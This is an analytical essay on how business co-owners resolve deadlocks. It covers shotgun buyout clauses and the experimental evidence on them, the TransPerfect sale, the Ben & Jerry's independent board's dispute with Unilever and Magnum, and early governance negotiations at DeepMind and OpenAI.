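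*Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) summarizes two conclusions about the shotgun from Preston McAfee's 1992 article, *Amicable Divorce*. The owner who receives the offer has an advantage over the one who makes it, and the company may go to the wrong owner. The example shows the first effect, since A's ignorance raised the price from 51 to 55. The second may matter less in practice, because with A's price at 55, the company goes to the wrong owner only if a half is worth between 55 and 60 to B, a one-in-twenty chance. Brooks and colleagues also cite a 2008 experiment by Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal, which found both shotguns and sealed bids efficient when the owners had to use them.

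### Why owners rarely pull the trigger

In practice, most clauses let owners choose whether to use them. In a 2007 survey by a trade association for American real estate investment trusts, all 33 respondents had shotgun clauses in their agreements, but 82 percent said they rarely or never used them.

Brooks and colleagues attribute this to bargaining. An owner who triggers the clause has to offer a fair price, but one who makes an ordinary offer to buy or sell can seek better terms, because refusing it leaves the other owner stuck in the deadlock. They cite Carlsberg, which shared a Russian brewing venture with Scottish & Newcastle under an agreement that contained a shotgun clause. In 2007 Carlsberg joined with Heineken to bid for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle. Scottish & Newcastle called this a breach of the agreement and began arbitration, but accepted the takeover in April 2008. A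 clause that covers only shares in the venture does not prevent one owner from taking over the other.

To test the theory, Brooks and colleagues had 116 students at the University of Alberta play 16 paid rounds in changing pairs. The partners in each pair owned equal halves of a company. Under joint ownership, the company was worth 150 in three quarters of cases and 400 in the rest. In either case, it was worth 100 more if one partner took it over. One partner picked one of six prices for a half share and made a single offer to buy, to sell, or to let the other partner choose whether to buy or sell at that price. If the other partner rejected an offer to buy or sell, the deadlock continued and the pair did not gain the extra 100.

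When both partners knew the low value applied, a shotgun offer at 125 gave each of them 125. An ordinary offer to buy at 105 gave the buyer 145 and the seller 105, still more than the 75 the seller would get by staying deadlocked. The theory therefore predicted ordinary offers, and the students mostly made them.

| Who knew the company's value | Shotgun offers, low / high value | Pairs left deadlocked, low / high value |
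|---|---|---|
| Both partners | 6% / 9% | 14% / 16% |
| Only the partner receiving the offer | 16% / 16% | 24% / 51% |
| Only the partner making the offer | 38% / 28% | 26% / 39% |

Roughly 15 percent of pairs stayed deadlocked even when both partners knew the value. Brooks and colleagues suggest that some students turned down offers they thought unfair, although accepting would have paid more. Deadlock was more common when one partner did not know the value. These less-informed partners most often offered to buy at 105, and when the company was worth 400 the better-informed partner always refused. The size of the effect of unequal information is uncertain. The raw failure rates differ by about 15 percentage points, but the paper's regressions put the benefit of equal information at only about 4 to 6 points.

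### Who should name the price

A compulsory shotgun offer ends the deadlock, but one partner still has to name the price. In *Shotguns and Deadlocks*, Landeo and Spier gave 62 students the same two company values and required one partner to make a shotgun offer. When the company was worth 500 under a single owner, the uninformed partner averaged 139 and the informed partner 361 if the uninformed partner named the price. If the informed partner named it, the averages were 242 and 258.

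Landeo and Spier conclude that the better-informed owner should make the offer, but their evidence is less one-sided than that suggests. When the company was worth only 250, pairs split it evenly in 82 percent of cases if the uninformed partner named the price and 60 percent if the informed partner did. Across both values, even splits were still slightly more common when the uninformed partner named the price (about 63 percent against 55). Landeo and Spier base their advice on how lopsided the result became when the company was valuable.

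Contracts usually don't say who must make the offer, so each partner may wait for the other. *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) reports an experiment in which 36 students played under rules that either required the informed partner to name a price or let both partners wait. When both could wait, uninformed partners held back 63 percent of the time and informed partners 33 percent. Neither made an offer in 24 percent of cases, so those pairs stayed deadlocked.

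When owners differ in ability, it is fairer for the less capable one to name the price, whereas differences in information favor having the better-informed one name it. In the example with A and B, the price was 51 when A, the more capable owner, named it, and 59 when B did. The person who runs a company is often both more capable and better informed than a partner who only put in money, and then no choice of who names the price corrects for both differences. The experiments used students playing for modest sums against anonymous partners, and they leave out grudges, which can matter more than information. Landeo and Spier describe the Decker brothers of Wisconsin, one of whom named a price almost three times the value of the other's stake, then refused to pay when his brother agreed to sell.

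### TransPerfect, where the owners had no agreed way to part

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded the translation company TransPerfect in 1992. Elting ended their engagement in 1997. The company grew to more than 3,500 full-time employees and made good profits. Its bylaws called for three directors unless the shareholders chose another number, but after 2007 only Elting and Shawe served. They had no agreed procedure that either could use to break a tie or buy the other out.

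Potter Anderson represented Elting in the litigation. The Court of Chancery found that the owners had blocked each other's plans to force concessions, including plans for acquisitions, pay and payments to shareholders. Shawe secretly read Elting's emails, including messages to her lawyers. Elting refused to pay the lawyers defending the company in a patent case. Acquisitions had normally brought in 16.5 to 20 percent of annual revenue, but the company made none after 2013.

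In May 2014 the two filed four lawsuits against each other. Elting asked for a custodian under section 226 of Delaware's corporation statute, on both deadlock grounds. One ground is that the shareholders cannot elect a board, which both sides agreed was the case. It requires no proof of injury. The other ground, a split board, requires irreparable injury, which the court also found. A profitable company can suffer such injury, for instance by losing staff, customers and reputation.

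After a six-day trial, the court appointed a custodian to mediate and later gave the owners another month to settle. When they still had not settled, the court ordered a sale in its decision of August 13, 2015. It had also considered leaving the owners to fight on or installing a custodian as a permanent tie-breaking director. It rejected the permanent custodian because both owners were fairly young and the court might have had to supervise them for decades. The court put Robert Pincus, a Delaware lawyer, in charge of the sale, and he also served as third director until it was complete.

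Shawe argued on appeal that section 226 did not allow the court to sell a solvent company against its owners' wishes. Under the section, a custodian must continue the business and not liquidate it, "except when the Court shall otherwise order". On February 13, 2017, a majority of the Delaware Supreme Court held that Shawe had raised the argument too late, but addressed it because the dissenting judge had. The majority read the exception as giving the court broad discretion, including the power to order a sale, but said the court should do so only after considering milder remedies. Cole Schotz's *Delaware Court Orders Sale of Solvent Company's Stock Despite Shareholder Objections* reports that the decision prompted a proposal for legislation to restrict such sales.

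Section 273, a more familiar route, lets the court dissolve a joint venture when its two shareholders each own half and cannot agree. Judges have often used it to sell profitable companies whole. It did not apply to TransPerfect because Shawe's mother held one of the company's 100 shares. She held it so that the company could call itself majority-owned by women, although Shawe treated it as his own. The trial judge said the case came "within a whisker" of section 273, and both courts drew on decisions under that section.

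### What the sale cost and what it raised

The court asked Pincus to consider several kinds of sale, including a shotgun between the two owners, Elting and Shawe. He recommended an auction open to outsiders as well. Chancellor Andre Bouchard writes in *In re TransPerfect Global* (2018) that Pincus's team approached about 97 firms, 65 of which signed confidentiality agreements. After several rounds, the leading bidders were Shawe and H.I.G., an investment firm that owned TransPerfect's main competitor.

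On November 19, 2017, Pincus signed an agreement for Shawe to buy Elting's shares. Elting would receive about $287.2 million after tax, and a news report posted by TransPerfect put the sale at $770 million. H.I.G. then offered Elting about $7.5 million more, but the auction was over and the agreement with Shawe ruled out rival deals. Elting, whose lawsuit had led to the sale, asked the court to reject it. Bouchard approved it in February 2018, and the Supreme Court affirmed his decision on May 3 (Fox Rothschild, *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc*, 2018).

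The dispute had taken almost four years. By its 2015 decision, the Court of Chancery had held twelve hearings and decided sixteen motions in a fight that involved eleven law firms. Pincus then hired an investment bank, a management consultancy and an accounting firm. A shotgun clause could have produced the same buyer within weeks, but perhaps not the same price. Bids from H.I.G. put pressure on Shawe. Elting said she wanted to buy the company herself but never put together a bid close to his. If she could not have raised the money in time, a shotgun clause would have exposed her to the kind of low offer that trapped B.

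### Whether buyouts suit AI developers

Buyout clauses work best between two owners with similar shares, similar wealth and the same information. Two founders of a young AI company may fit that description, but buying out a major shareholder in a large developer would take an enormous sum. Suppose a founder and a technology company each own 10 percent of a company worth $100 billion. If the technology company named a fair price, the founder would have to find $10 billion within 30 to 60 days or sell. Cramton and colleagues assume that every owner has enough cash for any payment, which is unlikely for a founder whose wealth consists of shares in the company. A shotgun clause would then let the richer owner buy out the poorer one cheaply.

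A partner that supplies computing power can distort the price even if it owns no shares. Suppose A and B's cloud provider will work only with A. Without computing power, a half might be worth 20 to B instead of 50. A could then name a price of 21, and B would sell even with plenty of cash, because buying would leave B with a company worth 40 minus the 21 paid, or only 19. If the cloud provider is itself a shareholder, buying its shares does not oblige it to keep supplying the company. The founders would need a supply contract that stays in force after the buyout.

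Debts and guarantees can outlast a buyout. In *Haley v. Talcott*, a 2004 Delaware case that Landeo and Spier discuss, two restaurant partners had an exit clause, but it left the departing partner personally liable for a loan on the property. The court found the clause inadequate and ordered that the company that owned the property be dissolved. An investor that has guaranteed an AI developer's data-centre leases would be in a similar position.

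Employees can quit over a buyout. In *Fulk v. Washington Service Associates* (2002), a Delaware court approved a shotgun sale between two equal owners under section 273. Laurence Long ran the business with his children, and they threatened to leave and compete if Bernard Fulk, who had supplied the money, took control. The custodian thought outsiders would probably bid less than either owner. He recommended that Long's side name the price, which fits the later advice to give that task to the better-informed owner. But Fulk's choice to buy or sell at that price was worth less if buying meant losing the people who made the company valuable. An investor who bought out the founders of an AI laboratory could lose its researchers in the same way. A court might not prevent this, since Bouchard refused to impose a general ban on competition by whichever TransPerfect founder sold.

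Court-ordered sales also suit large developers poorly. Section 273 applies only to companies with exactly two equal owners, and a developer that has raised several rounds of investment has many more. A court could order the sale of a deadlocked developer under section 226, but in the TransPerfect case the court told its custodian, Pincus, to keep the company running and maximize value for its shareholders. A custodian with the same instructions at an AI developer would have no reason to prefer a careful buyer to a reckless one offering the same price. A court might write different instructions for a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider more than the share price.

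Buyout clauses are hardest to apply to a mission guardian, a body meant to restrain the owners. The economic models assume that every owner has a price, and an investor usually does. Some investors also secure a way to exit without a buyout, as OpenAI's did with conversion rights. But Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so money would not compensate them for losing their power, and the public they are supposed to protect would receive none of it. A call option over their power would let the other side remove them whenever it could afford to. OpenAI's foundation could spend the proceeds of a buyout on charitable work, but it would lose its say over how the company develops AI. A guardian has to stay in place during a dispute to restrain the owners, so the parties need a rule for what happens when it refuses consent.

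## Ben & Jerry's: an independent board with a veto, 2000 to 2026

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's went through a dispute of this kind without a clear rule for settling it. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could veto some decisions about the brand and whom it could not dismiss. The two sides mostly kept their quarrels private for about twenty years. Then they fell out over sales in the occupied Palestinian territories, and by late January 2026 every independent director had left the board.

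### What the 2000 agreement gave each side

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote political causes as well as sell ice cream. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever (2000) valued its offer at $326 million, or $43.60 a share.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how the merger agreement and related documents divided control. Ben & Jerry's became a close corporation, which under Vermont law lets shareholders restrict the board's powers or do without a board. The board kept only the powers that the documents listed. Unilever had "primary responsibility" for finance, operations and anything not assigned to the board. It also chose the chief executive, to whom all employees reported, after consulting one or two board members.

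The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine were held by "Class I" directors, who elected their own successors. Unilever could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the Class I directors asked it to.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's historical social mission and for the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from introducing a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority of directors reasonably found the action inconsistent with the brand's integrity. With all eleven directors voting, a veto took six votes, so if Unilever's two directors opposed it, six of the nine Class I directors had to agree. The wording on the social mission was softer, requiring the board to "work together with the CEO" to build the mission into the business.

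The main remedy for breaking the agreement was a lawsuit. The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court injunction against breaches, and Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense.

An early dispute never reached court. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and conflict with the social mission, and Unilever kept the plant open. Closing a factory is also an operational decision, so Unilever might have won in court if it had not given way.

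### The decision on the occupied territories

Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and the licence also covered the occupied territories. In July 2020 the board, under its chair Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. On July 19, 2021 the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

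The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, also promised that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this and told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position. Fried and Reiter argue that the promise was also impractical, because Israeli law forbids companies that sell in Israel from refusing to sell in the settlements.

Each side could find support in the documents, both on this question and in the disputes that followed.

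| Disputed step | Wording that helps the independent directors | Wording that helps the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Ending sales in the territories | The board could stop a "licensing or other use" of the trademark | Unilever had primary responsibility for finance and operations |
| Taking political positions | The mission includes fighting injustice in "international communities" | The mission is "nonpartisan" and must stay consistent with its history |
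| Disqualifying directors | The owner "shall not otherwise remove" a director without the class's request | Terms last one year, and the agreement bars the election of an "Ineligible Director" |
| Suing over a breach | The directors are "custodians" of the brand | The companies are parties to the merger agreement, and the directors are not |

Fried and Reiter think the 2021 decision fell outside the social mission. The documents listed eleven priorities, such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to a growth hormone used on dairy cows, and none concerned the Middle East. In 2000 Ben & Jerry's had agreed to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. But the mission statement Fried and Reiter quote includes the aim to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", which is broad enough to cover the decision.

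The directors give their own reading in *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief they filed jointly with the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable foundation. They cite the "Peace Pop", which the company launched in 1988 to challenge Cold War spending, and a licensing clause that required the board's consent before Ben & Jerry's products were launched in a country engaged in significant human rights abuses. The clause supports their view that the mission included human rights abroad, but it covered only launches, and Zinger had already been selling in Israel for decades.

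Refusing to renew a licence is a decision about both values and revenue. The agreement made the chief executive's authority subject to the board's responsibilities, so the board had the stronger claim on any question of social mission or brand integrity. But the clauses that the two sides cite do not specify who decides whether a question falls into either category.

### The sale of the Israeli business and the settlement

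Zinger sued Ben & Jerry's and Unilever. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights he needed to run the business permanently in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew versions of the trademarks. He no longer needed a licence, so the board could not stop him by refusing to renew one. The board sued Unilever on July 5, arguing that the transfer breached the merger agreement.

The two sides settled that December, and Zinger kept the business. Unilever promised to respect the board's primary responsibility, and both sides agreed that decisions affecting the brand's integrity and the social mission should have the board's approval, but they left open which decisions those were. Unilever also promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, and a 2023 amendment added $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

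The rule for the $5 million was more precise. Mittal would choose the recipients, and Unilever could not unreasonably withhold its consent. When Unilever rejected the first two choices, the parties went to an arbitrator, who ruled in March 2024 that the refusal was reasonable. The ruling covered only those two groups. Mittal named two more, Unilever refused again, and the directors sued in November 2024.

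The board accused Unilever of blocking four statements about Gaza and, in January 2025, a post that mentioned Donald Trump. It also said that in March 2025 Unilever had decided to remove the chief executive, David Stever, before consulting the board's committee as the agreement required. Unilever denied censoring the company and said that Stever had resigned voluntarily. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, saying that the trustees resisted "basic oversight". Greenfield left in September, complaining that Unilever had stifled the brand's freedom to speak on social issues (Chapman, 2025, *Jerry of Ben & Jerry's quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed 'independence'*).

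### How Magnum replaced the directors

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. At about the same time, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to include a retroactive nine-year term limit, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining Class I directors resigned rather than sign. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), six of the eight board members had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

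The directors say this was effectively a removal, made without the written request that the merger agreement requires. Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). The rule against removal also appears in the company's articles of incorporation, the Vermont equivalent of a charter. Even if the articles outrank the bylaws, as a charter does in Delaware, a court would still have to decide whether making a director ineligible amounts to removal.

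That question is still open. On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He allowed the directors to challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims over missed payments continue. But he held that the merger agreement gave the Class I directors no right to sue on the company's behalf. This may conflict with Food Online's 2000 report, although that report concerned two board members, not the Class I directors as a group.

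Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new directors to the independent board and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reports that Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they provided "the right governance as per the merger agreement". The foundation had already announced that it would suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless it won in court. In July, Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, reported that Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation.

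Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March. In September, Magnum accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

### The argument that guardians can do too much

Fried and Reiter, who work at Harvard, warn that mission guardians can do too much. Critics usually expect them to do too little, because a company needs its investors' money and its founders' cooperation. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors chose their own successors, so investors could not replace them. The directors also had no incentive, such as pay tied to results, to pursue the mission effectively, and a mission of benefiting society is too open-ended to measure for that purpose. Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians can therefore cause "double trouble" by harming both investors and the mission as the guardians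 themselves understand it.

They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians who can override them to pursue a sharply conflicting mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They read OpenAI's 2023 board crisis as a second case of double trouble, and suggest that the same risk explains why Anthropic's shareholders can override its trust. Foundations control other companies with outside investors, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk, but their missions largely coincide with the investors' interests.

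Their evidence of harm to investors starts with the reaction to the 2021 announcement. More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York, whose main state fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, announced a sale, as did Florida, Texas, Illinois, Colorado and Arizona. Unilever said in March 2025 that at least nine states still listed it or Ben & Jerry's under their anti-boycott laws, almost three years after Zinger had taken over the Israeli business.

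The political backlash was real, but its cost to shareholders is harder to establish. New York's holding was less than 0.1 percent of Unilever's market value of about $150 billion. *Harvard Law* (Gioino 2026), an article for *Fortune*, puts the total divestment at almost $1 billion across seven states, although it names only six. Even that total is less than 0.7 percent of Unilever's market value, and Unilever itself loses no money when a fund sells its shares to another investor.

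Fried and Reiter also cite a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value in July 2021. They acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results around the same time, and the headline of the Business Insider report they cite links the fall to rising commodity prices. *Fortune* gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but many other things could have moved the price in that period. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

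The evidence on the mission is more direct. The directors wanted to end sales in the territories, but Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to expire, became an owner who can sell there indefinitely.

### What defenders of the board reply

Unilever brought about that result by transferring the rights, which the directors regard as a breach of contract. If a court had blocked the transfer, Zinger's licence would have expired at the end of 2022, although the other lawsuits might still have forced some sales to continue. The episode can therefore also be read as a sign that the guardians had too little power. Weiss (2026), a legal scholar, thinks outsiders who are supposed to protect a start-up's mission often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to its founders and investors. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misjudged the limits of their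 power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

The directors' brief concentrates on who could enforce Unilever's promises to Ben & Jerry's. If Unilever breaks them, only three parties could plausibly sue for the company: Unilever, the chief executive it appoints, or the independent board. The brief argues that the promises are illusory if the board cannot sue, because Unilever would have to sue itself or rely on an executive it can replace. It quotes a former Unilever chief counsel, who said of the permanent board, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." Castel rejected the directors' reading of the contract, but their practical objection still stands. The surviving claims let former directors contest the eligibility rules but do not give the board a general power to enforce the mission.

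Defenders can also point to results that get little weight in the double-trouble argument. By the directors' account, the board saved the Waterbury plant, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ingredients. Cohen also values the board for protecting the brand's willingness to "take stands that not everybody agrees with". A board that backed down whenever a stand became expensive would not protect that willingness, but investors would have more reason to accept such a board.

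Clearer drafting could have closed some of the gaps by naming an arbitrator to decide what counted as social mission, giving the independent directors an explicit right to sue with guaranteed funding, and barring the owner from changing the directors' eligibility without their consent. An arbitrator might have ruled for either side in 2021. The other two changes would have made the directors harder to defeat and left Unilever's investors more exposed to the losses that worry Fried and Reiter.

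## Early agreements on control at DeepMind and OpenAI, 2014 to 2021

When DeepMind's founders were selling their London laboratory to Google, they wanted a bargain much like the one Ben & Jerry's had struck with Unilever. They hoped to get Google's money and computers without giving Google final control over their most important work, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that can do intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. OpenAI's founders, who started their own laboratory partly so that Google would not build AGI first, fought among themselves over the same kind of control in 2017.

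### What Google signed and what it only discussed

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported at the time that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology. Senior DeepMind staff later confirmed that the board existed. But according to The Guardian, the company would not name the board's members, describe its discussions or confirm that it had ever officially met.

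In 2019, Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. An anonymous source familiar with the sale told Hodson that the two companies signed it in the year before the acquisition. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, and barred Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. A second source said that DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the panel. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

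On this account, Google owned DeepMind and covered its losses, but would lose control of AGI, DeepMind's most valuable product, once it worked. How well this protected the founders depended on details that neither company had disclosed. For example, three founders would have a majority on a panel of five but not on a panel of seven. Someone also had to decide when a program had become AGI.

Google kept ordinary control of the rest of the business, as its takeover of DeepMind's health division showed. Suleyman, who led the division, had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts or services, and had appointed a panel of outsiders to review the division's work. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and days later the two companies announced that Google's division would absorb DeepMind's. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days'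 notice but said no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

One member of the review panel, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman scoffed at the idea. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who headed the panel, defended it by saying that its members could speak openly, but this gave them no power to stop a merger.

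For years the founders also negotiated with Google for a separate legal structure. Parmy Olson reported on the talks in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The founders proposed, among other ideas, a legal form used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google rejected their request for more independence, according to The Verge Today's summary of Olson's article. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the effort was over and that an ethics board, mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

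According to one source, the companies signed a contract about AGI but never got beyond negotiating a separate structure. If the contract still bound Google in 2021, Google's executives could review DeepMind's everyday work but would have had to hand any AGI to the older panel. Any dispute about whether a program counted as AGI would therefore also have been about which board was in charge.

The founders had much more bargaining power before the sale than after it. In 2013 DeepMind had plenty of cash, and Facebook also wanted to buy it. By 2017 it was losing £282 million a year, which its sole shareholder could afford but few others would have covered. Hassabis still had the loyalty of researchers whom Google did not want to lose to a competitor, but he could not easily take them elsewhere without another source of money and computing power. A source close to the company told Hodson that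 Alphabet, Google's parent, had also made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment from the sale.

### Why OpenAI's founders reconsidered the nonprofit

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then a start-up investor, emailed Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit.

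That November, Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit with five directors: himself, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December.

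The plan had not allowed for the cost of computers. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that OpenAI should expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. He thought AGI might ultimately need up to $10 billion of hardware. Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, according to OpenAI figures reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Brockman suggested that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and later become a government project. Musk agreed that it was time to change course.

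### The board that Musk proposed

The founders then had to agree on who would own and run the new company. OpenAI (2024) published many of their messages in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI chose the messages and redacted parts of them while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, so the selection favours its side, but the messages still give a fairly detailed picture of the terms.

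On September 4 Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Brockman that Musk seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent. They understood that Musk would also always have three board seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was more. One asked whether a 50 percent vote on an even-sized board meant no action, and the other replied that the board would soon grow to at least seven.

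Musk set out a fuller plan about a week later. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats elected by the ordinary shareholders. The first investors, mostly Musk, would appoint four. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to twelve or, more probably, sixteen, as new investors and independent directors joined. Adding or removing any of these directors would require all but one of the existing directors to agree.

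If ordinary decisions needed a majority of the whole board, the plan would have worked like this:

| Size of board | Musk's four seats as a share | Votes for an ordinary decision | Votes to add another director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 12 | 33% | 7 | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 9 | 15 |

Musk's four appointees could have passed any ordinary decision while the board had seven members. They would have lost that power once an eighth director joined, but any two of them could have kept that director out. Musk's control would therefore have ended only if his own appointees voted to end it. A majority of the shares would also have let him block any change to the company's charter. A sunset clause would have solved the problem, for example by cutting his seats from four to two after a year, whether or not anyone else had joined.

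Musk called a quarter of the votes his minimum comfort level and did not present the proposal as a plan for permanent control. He wrote that if everyone else the founders had invited onto the board opposed them, "we should probably lose". In his experience, directors were reasonable people and a single vote almost never decided anything important. The owners of the Ringling circus and Giant Food, however, had fought over single deciding votes.

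### The end of the negotiations

On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they were willing to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable", but that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they were still worried because he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

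They had doubts about Altman too. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, complained that his stated reasons kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. But they credited him with acting as a counterweight to Musk and resisting terms they had been ready to accept.

Musk had apparently told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it. If they were right, the ability to leave protects researchers least when the stakes are highest. But that depends on how easily the company can replace them. In 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff and would have struggled without its leading scientist.

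Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told them to either "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he would just be paying for them to create a start-up. He added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

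Musk and OpenAI's researchers each had an effective veto over the proposed company, although no vote had been held, because Musk could withhold his money and the researchers could withhold their work. They had not agreed what would happen if they deadlocked, so the existing nonprofit continued. This did not suit either side for long, since both had already concluded that donations could not pay for the computers they needed.

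### Musk's exit

According to OpenAI, Musk next proposed absorbing it into Tesla, but the staff did not want to work there. The founders had considered raising money by selling a new digital currency, which Musk refused to support. On January 31, 2018, he wrote that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google and that he saw only two ways forward: a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work. He called the board "very weak" and warned that he would reduce his involvement to almost nothing unless things changed. Brockman argued for expanding OpenAI and trying to keep it a nonprofit.

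Musk left the board in February and told the staff that he would pursue AI at Tesla. OpenAI was a nonprofit without shares, so Musk had nothing to sell and no financial claim to settle. OpenAI says he later declined several offers of equity in its for-profit arm. The power struggle ended with Altman as chief executive (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*).

OpenAI presents the episode as proof that Musk wanted a for-profit company under his own control. The emails support this for September 2017, but they also show that he offered to let OpenAI continue as a nonprofit when the talks collapsed. OpenAI is the only source for some of its other claims, such as its recollection of a call in which Musk said he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

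### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which is a statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race that left no time for safety precautions.

OpenAI planned to settle the specifics in "case-by-case agreements". It said a typical trigger "might" be a "better-than-even chance" that the project would succeed within two years, so even this threshold was only an example. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it leaves most of the other terms undefined.

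The promise names nobody to judge whether the trigger has occurred, so the decision falls to whoever runs OpenAI. Suppose they give a competitor a 55 percent chance of building AGI within two years and themselves 20 percent. If they also trust the competitor, the promise clearly applies. But if they put their own chances at 60 percent, it is unclear whether the competitor is about to succeed "before we do". People who have spent years building a system have an obvious reason to choose the second estimate. If two developers had made the same promise and each thought it was ahead, neither would stop.

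The Charter also does not specify what stopping and assisting involve. Stopping could mean halting the training of new models, withdrawing products, or only avoiding copying the competitor's research. Assisting could mean lending staff or computers, or handing over OpenAI's models. The competitor might not want the help, and might become less careful after receiving it.

Leaving these questions open was defensible, because in 2018 nobody knew which companies would be close to AGI, and a rigid test might have obliged OpenAI to help a project it had good reason to distrust. But it also means that a competitor cannot invoke the promise and no outsider decides whether OpenAI has broken it. An independent panel with access to both developers' work could have judged whether the promise applied, and the terms of the help could still have been left open.

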